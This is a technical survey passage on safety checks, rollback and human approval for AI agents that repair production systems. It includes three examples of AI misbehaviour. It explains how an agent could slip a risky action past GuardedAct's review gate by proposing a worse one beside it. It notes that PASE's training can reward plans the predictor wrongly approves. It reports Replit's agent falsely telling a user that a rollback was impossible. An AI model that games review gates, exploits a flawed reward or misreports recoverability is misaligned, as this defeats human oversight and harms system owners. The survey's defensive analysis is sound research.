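A configuration rollback never scores below 0.90, so at the default threshold GuardedAct never refers one to a person, however much it could break. Step A would probably count as a configuration rollback, so it would run unattended even if the simulation showed that the old version of checkout couldn't save any orders. GuardedAct also labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with those of 50 past incidents. These labels could help identify a dangerous rollback, but the rule for automatic execution doesn't use them.

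Because blast radius is divided by B_max, an agent could also get a risky action past the gate by listing a worse one beside it. If step B is the only proposal, its blast radius is the largest, so its RC is 0.10 and a person must review it. If the model also proposes a much worse action, with a blast radius of 2, step B's blast radius is only 25% of the maximum. Its RC rises to 0.775 and it runs without review, although the restart would still cut off the warehouse for 40 seconds. A fixed upper limit on the blast radius would prevent this, and would also stop a harmful rollback.

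### The GuardedAct trial

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on DeathStarBench, a demonstration social network running as 30 small units on Kubernetes. They injected five types of fault, each in 100 of the 500 runs: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, an invalid setting and an unstable network link. They compared GuardedAct with a language model whose repairs ran immediately, a fixed rulebook, and a language model limited to the five types of action but without simulation.

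| | Direct execution | Fixed rulebook | Typed actions only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Unaffected services harmed by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions referred to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Direct execution did the most damage when the fault was a memory leak, harming 35% of the previously unaffected services. The model tended to restart the leaking service, and the effects spread through three other services. Step B would do harm in much the same way.

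The typed list, which restricts the model to five types of action, cut the rate of harm from 25.6% to 14.2%, more than half of the total reduction. Simulation and human review together cut it to 5.2%, but the trial's design makes their effects hard to separate. GuardedAct referred 35% of its actions to people, but the paper doesn't explain who reviewed them or what they decided. Recovery took 61 seconds on average, including about eight seconds for each simulation, which leaves little time for anyone to read a proposal. If the experimenters stood in for operators and always chose well, their decisions account for part of the improvement.

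When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, where people reviewed 28% to 50% of actions. They report a harm rate below 4% in that range, but their main results show 5.2% at a threshold of 0.6, which is within it. Either figure could be correct, and both come from a single application with known faults.

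The simulation's usefulness also depends on a correct diagnosis. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action targeting the wrong service can look safe in the replica and still run automatically. If the shop's agent blamed a database that nothing depended on, restarting it would have almost no blast radius. The gate would approve the restart, and checkout would stay down.

### Predictors that learn from past repairs

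A learned predictor needs no replica at the time of the incident. *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes PASE, in which a language model builds a plan from typed actions such as restarting a service or rerouting traffic. A small neural network, trained on records of earlier faults, then predicts how each action will change the system's state and its health measurements. PASE feeds each predicted state into the next prediction until the end of the plan. It runs the plan only if the predicted risk and remaining damage are low enough. One prediction takes 42 milliseconds, compared with about eight seconds for a GuardedAct simulation.

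The evidence for PASE is weak. Tan and colleagues state that it reduces average recovery time by over 40%, but in their results PASE took 72 seconds and its three rivals took 85, 105 and 115 seconds. That is a reduction of 15% against the fastest rival and 37% against the slowest. When PASE ran its plans without checking them, recovery took 76.5 seconds, and the 4.5-second difference is well within the variation between runs. The check did raise a "safety score" from 0.58 to 0.89, but the paper doesn't define this score.

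Tan and colleagues also report a 92% correlation between the predictor's scores and whether plans succeeded "in the real environment". That would be valuable evidence, but their experiments used a dataset of recorded faults, and they don't explain how they determined whether a new plan would have fixed a past failure.

During PASE's training, a second learning program adjusts the planner's instructions, and part of its reward depends on the predictor approving the plan. It can therefore earn reward by steering the planner towards plans that the predictor wrongly approves. The rest of the reward depends on actual recovery time and cost, which limits the problem for common faults. For rare faults, neither program has much data to correct it, and Tan and colleagues warn that PASE may still produce risky plans. For example, if the shop has never restarted its database while every connection was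 in use, its records contain no example of what step B would do.

### Using the planner as its own simulator

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu have a language model predict the consequences of its own proposals instead of using a separate predictor. They also give a mathematical bound on how often the method goes wrong.

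The method uses a small model trained on 68,000 security incidents, most of them synthetic. It represents progress as six numbers between 0 and 1, one for each stage of the response: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring service. At each step, the model proposes three actions. For each one, it simulates three recoveries, predicting the six numbers after every further action until all of them reach 1. The method then picks the action with the shortest average recovery.

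The bound concerns "hallucinated" actions, a term the paper defines in an unusual way. Let J(*s*) be the expected time still needed to recover from state *s*. An action that leads from *s* to a new state *s′* is hallucinated if

J(*s*) − E[J(*s′*)] = 0

A hallucinated action makes no progress. Step B isn't hallucinated under this definition, because it frees connections and brings checkout closer to recovery. But the definition doesn't cover effects on the warehouse, so a low hallucination rate doesn't mean a plan is safe.

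Hammar and colleagues prove two results. The first is that the method will choose a useful action if at least one of the proposals is useful and

δ > 2η · ‖J‖ · (‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the least time that any useful action saves, and ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖ are the longest true and predicted recovery times, which must be finite. The error η is the largest sum, over all states and actions, of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state. The proof also assumes that enough recoveries are simulated for their average to match the model's expectation.

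This condition is very strict. The average recovery in the experiments took 13.46 units of time. Using that figure for both ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖ gives 2 × 13.46 × 14.46, or about 389, so η must be smaller than δ/389. If every useful action saves at least one unit of time, η must stay below 0.0026. Suppose the model gives an action a 99% chance of success when the true chance is 98%. Its estimate is one percentage point too high for success and one too low for failure, so η is at least 0.02, nearly eight times the limit. Using the longest recovery times, as the condition requires, would lower the limit further.

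The condition also fails if any available action lengthens the expected recovery time. The definition counts every action that changes this time as non-hallucinated, so an action that lengthens it would make δ negative, and the inequality could not hold. Hammar and colleagues say that δ is positive by definition, but this is true only if no action can delay recovery, and many actions can in real operations.

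The second result concerns the chance that every proposal is useless, in which case choosing between them can't help. To estimate the model's hallucination rate *h*, a team checks *L* of its actions and finds the fraction ĥ that are hallucinated. The chance that the true rate is much higher is limited by

P(*h* ≥ ĥ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²*L*)

With 30 checked actions, setting ε to 0.28 makes the right-hand side about 0.01. If 6 of the 30 were hallucinated, the team could be 99% confident that *h* is below 0.48. The chance that three independent proposals are all useless would then be below 0.48³, or 11%, and for six proposals it would be about 1%. This is why the paper describes the risk as one that more planning time can make arbitrarily small.

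That conclusion assumes that *h* is the same in every incident. Suppose the model misreads one incident in five and proposes only useless actions for it, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average rate of useless actions is still 20%. If the rate were 20% in every incident, three proposals would all fail in 0.8% of cases. Here they all fail in 20% of cases, and a hundred proposals would do no better. The model's simulations are also likely to be wrong for the incidents it misreads, so both results are weakest in the same cases.

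The method worked well in tests, although its accuracy probably fell short of what the proof requires. Recovery time here is a count of actions, not minutes, with a penalty for superfluous steps. On logs from 25 recorded attacks, the method averaged 13.46, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. Without the lookahead, the method's average rose to 20.87. Hammar and colleagues scored the plans against reference answers, so this comparison doesn't show what the actions would have done to a working system.

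Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, ran the proposed actions in a digital twin, a virtual replica of the affected system. The twin consisted of five servers, a gateway and an attacker's machine, all running as containers on one virtual network. If an action failed to execute in the twin, the planner ruled it out. Their method recovered the system from about 90% of the attacks. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75%, and two earlier methods, including the lookahead method without a twin, reached 50% to 65%.

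However, Gao and colleagues measured recovery in the same twin used to check the actions, so the environment model matched the "real" system exactly. Their result is good evidence that testing an action in a perfect replica works better than imagining its outcome, but it can't show how much of that advantage would remain in production.

### How closely replicas match real systems

Stand-in services often imitate the real ones poorly. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) compared several kinds on 110 test scenarios from three small applications. The most common kind records real requests and responses, then answers each new request with the response to the closest recorded one. In one application, the payment service refuses any charge above $100, but this kind of stand-in approved a charge of $100.01 because it had never recorded a refusal. Across all the scenarios, such stand-ins returned the values that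 the calling program relied on in at most 1% of cases. The scenarios concentrated on errors, limits and other unusual behaviour, so the rate for everyday requests would be higher, but a repair is likely to provoke unusual behaviour.

In Zhang's alternative, a language model answers each request as it arrives. When the model could read the real service's source code, it returned the right values in 93% of scenarios. Without the code, it did so in 18%, and a stronger model helped very little. The shop could supply the code for checkout and the warehouse, but not for a payment company's service. Each answer also takes 1.5 to 3 seconds, which is too slow to study what happens in the seconds after a restart.

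The same weakness could hide the fault in step A. A stand-in for the shop's database, built from recent recordings, is based only on orders from release 42. When release 41 sends an order in the old format, the stand-in may match it to a recorded order and reply that the new order was saved. GuardedAct's stand-ins replay measurements instead of responses, so Zhang's figures don't apply to them directly. But these stand-ins have a similar limitation, because five minutes of measurements rarely include an example of the action under test.

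Emulated cloud services leave out other behaviour. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) tested banking software on an AWS emulator and reports that the emulator didn't reproduce the cloud services' response times, the limits they place on heavy users, or network delays between components. Its load balancer also handled failures differently. These details affect how quickly services reconnect to a database after a restart.

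A simulator can be useful without being exact if it only has to rank the options correctly. Namyar and colleagues built SWARM on this idea to choose among network repairs, including doing nothing. For the most common type of failure, its choice was at most 9% worse than the best one in an emulated network, and for harder failures it was at most 29% worse. SWARM can assess a network of more than 16,000 servers within five minutes.

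Namyar and colleagues also tested SWARM on physical switches and servers with two faulty links. It picked the best repair for one goal and came within 1% of the best for the other, whereas the worst repair would have made the slowest transfers take more than ten times as long. This is stronger evidence than a test inside the simulator, but it covers only one failure pattern on laboratory equipment. SWARM also ignores temporary effects, such as the packets a switch drops while rebooting. A similar simulator for databases would compare the shop before and after step B and find more free connections, but it would miss the 40 seconds in between.

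Apart from the unexplained correlation for PASE, none of these studies compares the predicted harm of a repair with the harm it did in production, so a team that relies on a replica would have to make that comparison itself. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a procedure that the shop could adapt to a routine restart of its database. Before the restart, the shop would decide what to measure (such as the time each service takes to reconnect), how large an error to accept, and which failed runs to exclude. It would then restart the real database and its copy at the same time with the same script, and compare the distributions of the results. One restart gives few measurements, so the shop would have to repeat this over several maintenance nights.

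Adding more checks inside the replica cannot replace this comparison. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) warns that checks that rely on the same biased simulation can all miss the same error.

A replica that passes on maintenance nights may still fail during an incident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a digital twin can match average traffic and still get rare bursts wrong, and recommends comparing the slowest responses and the recovery from failures as well as the averages. Step B would cause such a burst, because checkout, the warehouse and the reporting service will all reconnect at once when the database comes back, and the backlog of orders will arrive with them. A useful rehearsal would therefore begin with all 200 connections in use and a full queue.

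## Checking that the plan can be undone

Any of the checks described so far can miss a fault, and the resulting damage depends largely on whether the team can undo the plan. If release 41 of checkout can't save orders, the team can redeploy release 42 within minutes, but if the plan deletes a queue that held the only copy of paid orders, nobody can recover them. A mistake in the diagnosis, the rules or the simulation does less damage when every step of the plan has a working undo.

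Before running the plan, the team has to check that it can be undone, because undoing most changes requires something saved in advance, such as a copy of the data or the old value of a setting.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if a second action can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if a second action can offset its effects without erasing them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a message that cancels an earlier, mistaken notification. An action that allows neither is irreversible.

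*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever runs the plan must already have permission to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state. The commands in the shop's four steps may not show whether each step meets these conditions.

| Step | Undo | What the undo can't repair | Class |
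|---|---|---|---|
| A. Return checkout to release 41 | Deploy release 42 again | Sales lost in the meantime | Reversible, if release 41 has written nothing that release 42 can't read |
| B. Raise the connection limit and restart | Set the limit back to 200 and restart again | Work that the two restarts interrupted | Compensable |
| C. Open the firewall | Delete the rule | Data that outsiders copied while it was open | Reversible only if no outsider got in |
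| D. Delete the backlog | None | The paid orders | Irreversible |

Step C is the easiest to misjudge. Deleting the rule restores the firewall's original settings in seconds, but it doesn't retrieve any customer records that have leaked. Since nobody can know beforehand whether an outsider will connect, a cautious team would treat the step as irreversible.

Copying the queue first would make step D compensable at best, because customers would still receive their goods late. The agent would also need permission to write messages back, which doesn't follow from its permission to delete them.

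People can disagree about these classes. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register that rates 536 tools on a similar five-level scale. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these new ratings, 75 matched the register and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from unstated assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. A label such as "reversible" should therefore include the conditions under which it holds.

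Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that checks for an undo before an action runs. An expert lists the undo for each tool, with a score from 0 for irreversible to 1 for fully reversible. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(plan) = min φ(step)

If step A scores 0.9, step B scores 0.7, and steps C and D score 0, the whole plan scores 0. Correcting C and copying the queue before D might raise the lowest score to 0.7, but POLAR would still refuse the plan because Kang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.80.

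This strictness reduced task completion in some of their tests on simulated customer-service tasks. Average scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and half of those were weaker models handling airline bookings. On retail tasks, the larger model gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented. Referring risky actions to a person may hurt performance less than refusing them. When Cai and colleagues removed GuardedAct's rollback-confidence gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points.

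### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human help and reverses any repair that makes matters worse. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither can change anything. A mitigation agent carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses them.

STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score:

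μ(*s*) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises about speed or availability), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a total crash has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent makes each repair as a transaction, a group of commands that STRATUS either keeps or reverses as a whole:

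1. **Checkpoint.** The agent records the current state, *s*_pre.
2. **Execute.** It runs its commands in order, which leads to a new state, *s*_post.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the system hasn't crashed and μ(*s*_post) ≤ μ(*s*_pre), STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores *s*_pre.

Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent at a time may change the system, that the undo restores *s*_pre exactly, and that no transaction has more than *K* commands, where *K* is 20 in their experiments.

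From these assumptions they prove that when a transaction ends, severity is never above *b*, its level when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof is a short induction. Severity starts at *b*. Suppose it is at most *b* at some moment between transactions. If an agent then only reads data, the state doesn't change. If a transaction commits, the commit rule ensures that μ(*s*_post) ≤ μ(*s*_pre) ≤ *b*. If a transaction aborts, the undo restores *s*_pre, whose severity was at most *b*. Severity is therefore still at most *b* after any number of these events. The proof doesn't use the limit *K*, which is there to restrict how much an agent can do before STRATUS compares the scores.

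Most of this happens after the agent has acted, but STRATUS checks beforehand that every action has an undo. If an action has no undo, STRATUS rejects it or replaces it with a recoverable version, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The shop could likewise replace "purge_queue" in step D with an action that moves messages to a holding queue. This would relieve the database just as quickly and keep the orders.

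STRATUS saves the previous state of each object that a command changes and adds it to a stack. The undo agent restores these states in reverse order, starting with the latest change. This suits Kubernetes, where operators describe the state they want and the software adjusts the running system to match, so restoring an old description often restores the old behaviour.

### What the guarantee leaves out

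In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The values in between, which they call "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents, and customers still experience the effects. Successful repairs can also raise severity temporarily. For example, moving work off a machine raises it from 12 to 18 before it drops to 9. The limit of 20 commands doesn't limit how long this lasts, since a single command can start a database operation that runs for an hour.

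The score covers only alerts, service levels and machines. Suppose the shop has four alerts, each with a weight of 1, and one broken agreement with a weight of 5, so its severity is 9. Step C changes none of these, so severity stays at 9. The commit rule accepts an equal score, so STRATUS would commit the change and leave the database open to the internet. Step D would silence the queue alert and reduce severity to 8, so the commit rule would accept it too, and only the requirement for an undo would stop it.

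The proof also assumes that only agents change the system between transactions. A failing system often gets worse on its own, for instance as the backlog grows and sets off more alerts, so the guarantee can limit only the harm that the agent adds. If a repair crashes the software that carries out commands, the undo agent may have no way to send its own commands.

The most important assumption is that the undo is exact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly for data inside applications and effects on outside systems.

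### Whether undo helps agents repair systems

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into running demonstration applications.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, with an undo after each failure | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 s |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 1,222 s |
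| One attempt | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 73 s |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt did, apparently because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems when it could retry, with or without undo, and 11% with a single attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that restarting the affected programs cleared the alerts in eight of those problems, so the agent rarely needed a change that was worth undoing.

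GPT-4o dates from 2024, and results with newer models are less clear. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on 90 harder problems. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5%, more than any other agent. Clark and colleagues, some of whom also built STRATUS, credit its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code reached 76.3%. These comparisons are between whole agents, so they don't isolate the effect of undo.

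In the same tests, retrying seemed to make a wrong diagnosis less harmful. Without the disturbances, STRATUS still fixed 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.8 attempts in those cases, compared with 1.9 when its diagnosis was right.

An agent that retries after a rollback also has to update its memory. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the environment and discards the agent's beliefs about the environment's current state, but keeps the lessons from the failed attempt. After undoing step A, for example, the agent should forget that checkout runs release 41 but remember that release 41 can't save orders. The method raised average success by up to 6.6 percentage points over other approaches, though the tests used general agent tasks, not IT operations.

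### What breaks an exact undo

The most common loss from undoing a change is work done after it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the second edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

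Databases have the same problem. When Waghmare and Sufi undid the creation of a table by deleting it, they also lost a row that somebody had since added, yet the database looked exactly as it had at the start. This is a reason for the shop to keep each undo narrow. Setting the connection limit back to 200 doesn't affect new orders, whereas restoring last night's snapshot of the database would erase all of today's orders.

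Step A is itself a rollback, and it fails because of a change in how programs store or exchange data. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, such changes are the most common obstacle to returning to an older version. For example, if a new version starts compressing its files, the old version can't read them.

AWS avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. A team can safely go back from the second release to the first but no further, so AWS usually waits a few days between them to be sure it won't need to go back further. If the shop had changed its table layout this way, release 41 could have read the new tables and step A would have been safe.

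Some actions have effects outside the system that cannot be undone. Vanlightly points out that nobody can unread an email. A refund compensates for a mistaken card payment, but both transactions stay on the customer's statement.

Caches and credentials cause less obvious problems. Restarting a database clears the data it keeps in memory, and restoring the old settings doesn't reload that data, so queries can stay slow for a while. An exact undo may be the wrong goal for credentials. If a repair replaces a leaked password, restoring the old configuration brings back a password that an attacker knows.

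The agent that caused the damage may also misjudge how to reverse it. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one anyway and recovered the database. Gemini CLI couldn't return the files it had lost because it still assumed they were in a folder that didn't exist. Vanlightly therefore suggests that recovery may have to rely on controls outside the agent. STRATUS's undo agent partly addresses this problem because it reverses a recorded list of changes without having to reason about what happened.

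### Sagas

When exact undo is impossible, a plan can pair each step with a compensating action. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem called such a sequence a saga in 1987. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. A safer version of the shop's plan could look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
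| 1 | Pause the warehouse's work | Resume it |
| 2 | Move the backlog to a holding queue | Move it back |
| 3 | Raise the connection limit to 400 and restart the database | Set it to 200 and restart again |
| 4 | Return the orders to the main queue in small batches | Stop, and move unprocessed orders to the holding queue |

Suppose the database runs short of memory after step 3. The shop lowers the limit and restarts, then moves the backlog back, then resumes the warehouse's work. If it resumed that work first, the second restart would cut the warehouse off again.

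The compensating action has to exist before the step runs. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) enforces this by requiring every change to register its inverse in advance. It also separates changes that are safe to repeat from those that aren't. Setting a limit to 200 twice does no harm, but if an order is added to a queue twice, the customer may be charged or supplied twice. If the connection drops while the shop is moving its backlog back, the software needs a record of which orders have already arrived so that it doesn't add them again.

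*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends requiring explicit authorisation for actions that have no compensating action. A plan can also put such actions last. The shop could delete the copies in its holding queue a week later, once it has confirmed that every order went out.

Established workflow tools such as AWS Step Functions support sagas, but few AI agents have anything comparable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and the ability to reverse effects on outside systems in even fewer.

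### Staged rollout

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system, then to larger parts if nothing goes wrong. Brooker (2022) explains that this reduces how much of the system a failure affects, but doesn't make a failure less likely. A staged rollout works only if the team waits long enough between stages for problems to appear and has monitoring that would reveal them.

The shop could put release 41 on one of its 20 checkout servers first. Orders sent to that server would fail, and the shop could stop before changing the other 19. The other steps are harder to divide. The main database can't be partly restarted, and a firewall rule that admits the whole internet exposes the data even if the shop removes it after ten minutes.

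Faults that take time to appear can pass through the stages undetected. In October 2025, an incompatible configuration spread across Azure Front Door, Microsoft's global network for delivering websites. mohitmishra786's *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* reports that servers began crashing only after they had passed their health checks. Microsoft now has each server test every configuration change in a separate, expendable process before the live one receives it. This catches immediate crashes but would still miss a delayed fault unless the test lasts long enough.

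A rollback may also need to be done in stages. After the Front Door failure, Microsoft restored the last configuration known to work, but said it had to bring traffic back gradually to avoid overloading recovering servers (quoted in The Stack's *Azure network outage*). During another incident, on 1 October 2026, Azure started its rollback in one region and checked the results there first (Azure, 2026).

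### Testing a rollback

A written rollback plan shows that someone has thought about how to undo a change, but not that the rollback will work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and preparing the old configuration, compatible data formats and any migration steps in advance.

AWS tests both the upgrade and the rollback before a release. Engineers install the new version on about half the servers in a test environment, so that both versions run together, and then on the rest. They then return all the servers to the old version in the same stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. AWS learned to use several servers for each service after tests with one server, which can't run two versions side by side, missed faults that later appeared in production.

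Testing should continue after the old version starts. The engineers behind Amazon's database DynamoDB, in a passage quoted by Willison (2022), warn that the system after a rollback may differ from the one before the change. They deliberately roll the software back and then run functional tests on it. For step A, that would mean placing test orders through release 41 on a copy of the current database, where the first order would fail.

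The team should also measure how long the rollback takes and decide what will trigger it. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* advises starting the rollback automatically when a preset condition is met, such as a failed test. Microsoft considers about ten minutes a practical target for returning Azure Front Door to a working configuration. According to mohitmishra786, engineers in the 2025 outage had to edit the saved configuration by hand, and reloading it then took four hours.

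Based on Waghmare and Sufi's results, a test must also include some new work between the change and its undo, which is easy to overlook. To test the holding queue, the shop could put 1,000 invented orders in a test queue, move them out, place ten more orders, and then run the compensating action with the agent's own permissions. The test passes only if the queue ends up with all 1,010 orders, each exactly once.

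## Explaining the plan to the person who approves it

A person usually decides whether a plan runs, even when it has passed its automated checks and has a tested rollback. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders, 19 of whom had agents in production. None of the 19 let an agent take high-risk actions without human involvement. The survey is small, but it suggests that much depends on what the approver knows when deciding.

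### What an approver needs to know

The approver often took no part in the investigation and may have only a few minutes to decide. They need to know why the agent proposes this plan instead of the obvious alternative, what evidence supports the diagnosis, what could go wrong, and what nobody has checked. The review bundle contains most of this information, but someone still has to turn it into an explanation.

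A poor explanation of step A might read:

> Checkout began to fail shortly after release 42. Returning to release 41, the last stable version, is a standard, low-risk fix that should restore service within minutes.

This explanation gives no evidence for "low-risk", and its only reason for blaming the release is the timing. A tired engineer would probably accept it anyway, because nothing in it looks wrong. A better explanation would answer each of the approver's questions separately.

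| Question | Answer for step A |
|---|---|
| Why this step? | When release 42 went live at 01:40, checkout held 60 database connections. By 02:04 it held 150 of the 200 (query 9). Release 41 never held more than 70. |
| Why not just restart checkout? | That would free the connections, but at the present rate release 42 would use them up again in about 25 minutes. |
| What else could be the cause? | The monthly reporting job started at 02:00, but it holds only 20 connections (query 9). |
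| What could go wrong? | If release 41 can't save orders, checkout will look healthy while every order fails. Redeploying release 42 takes four minutes. |
| What is still unchecked? | **The plan assumes that release 41 can read and write the current tables.** The agent took the table layout from an inventory older than release 42. A test order through release 41 on a copy of today's database would settle the question in three minutes. |

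The last row shows the fault in step A. An agent that overlooked the assumption when writing the plan could easily overlook it again when explaining the plan, so the shop shouldn't rely on the agent to report it. The description of the "roll_back" action already lists "tables fit 41" as a precondition, so a simple program could fill in that row by copying every precondition that nobody has confirmed on the live system.

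### Why this action rather than another

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed plans from three scenarios to 15 people and collected 168 questions about them. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of all 168 had the form "why A rather than B?" The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action at all. Another 35 asked why the plan used one action instead of a specific alternative.

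A contrastive explanation answers a question like "Why did the planner do A rather than B?" by showing what would happen if it did B. Krarup and colleagues turn the question into a constraint, add it to the planning problem, and run the same planner again. The plan checker VAL confirms that the new plan is valid, and the user sees both plans side by side with their costs.

In one example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, carry pallets between six warehouse shelves arranged in a ring. Jerry takes a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 by way of shelves 4 and 5, and the whole plan takes 20 units of time. A user asks why Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5. To answer, the planner has to find a plan without that drive. Jerry's route takes 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 units, while going round the other way would take 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. Tom could fetch the pallet instead, but no alternative can be faster because the original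 plan was already the fastest possible. The user learns how much time, if any, avoiding the drive would add, without having to understand how the planner works.

The shop's approver might ask why step B restarts the database. Suppose the agent can also restart individual services. If database restarts were forbidden, the planner might propose restarting the 20 checkout servers one at a time. That would take ten minutes instead of 40 seconds, and the connections could run out again because the limit would still be 200, but the warehouse would stay online. An approver who sees this comparison may well prefer the alternative.

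On benchmark problems, answering a question added a median of under four seconds of planning time, although one question added nearly two minutes. A more serious limit is that both plans come from the same environment model. If the model contains the old table layout, comparing step A with a patch to release 42 will make the rollback look faster and just as safe.

The method also needs a planning program that searches for the best plan under the new constraint. A language model can write an alternative, but it may write a weak one that makes its first proposal look good by comparison. The shop should run the same checks on both plans before the approver compares them.

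### Where the approver's picture differs from the planner's

An approver may find a plan strange because the planner knows something the approver doesn't. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan et al., 2017) proposes explaining only that difference in knowledge. It treats the planner and the person as each having a model of the situation, and defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model.

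Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in model M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner has chosen a plan that is cheapest in its own model but not in the person's. A complete explanation changes the person's model into a new model M′ in which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

After the corrections, the person can see that no better plan would work. On this view, the best explanation is the one with the fewest corrections.

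In the worked example, a robot called Fetch can topple over if it drives with its arm stretched out. Asked to move a block, it plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, drive, and put down the block. A person who doesn't know about the toppling expects the same plan without the tuck. The robot's model contains three facts that the person's model lacks: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person needs to hear only the first, which rules out the three-action plan and makes the robot's plan the shortest one left.

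The same method could explain the safer version of the shop's plan, which pauses the warehouse before restarting the database. An approver who wonders what the warehouse has to do with checkout only needs to know that both use the same database.

However, the shortest explanation can leave out what matters most. Suppose the approver thinks the database can change its connection limit without a restart and doesn't know the warehouse uses it. To the approver, step B of the original plan looks needlessly drastic. Learning that a new limit requires a restart is enough to make step B look like the best option, so the shortest explanation leaves out the warehouse. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter type of explanation, which must still hold whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later. It may be longer, but it suits an approval better.

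The method also assumes the planner is right. In step A, the approver may remember that the last release changed the tables, while the agent's model is out of date. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side's model can change. If an explanation states the agent's assumptions, the approver can correct them.

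Another difficulty is that software rarely has information about what a person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect people to supply their whole mental model, so it uses a language model to guess from the person's question how their model differs from the robot's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that the mathematics assumes people are perfectly rational, but reports that the explanations have still been useful in many scenarios.

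### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Contrastive explanation and model reconciliation were designed for planning programs, whose choices follow from a written model. A language model's account of its choices is not guaranteed to reflect how it made them. Before answering, a language model usually writes a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

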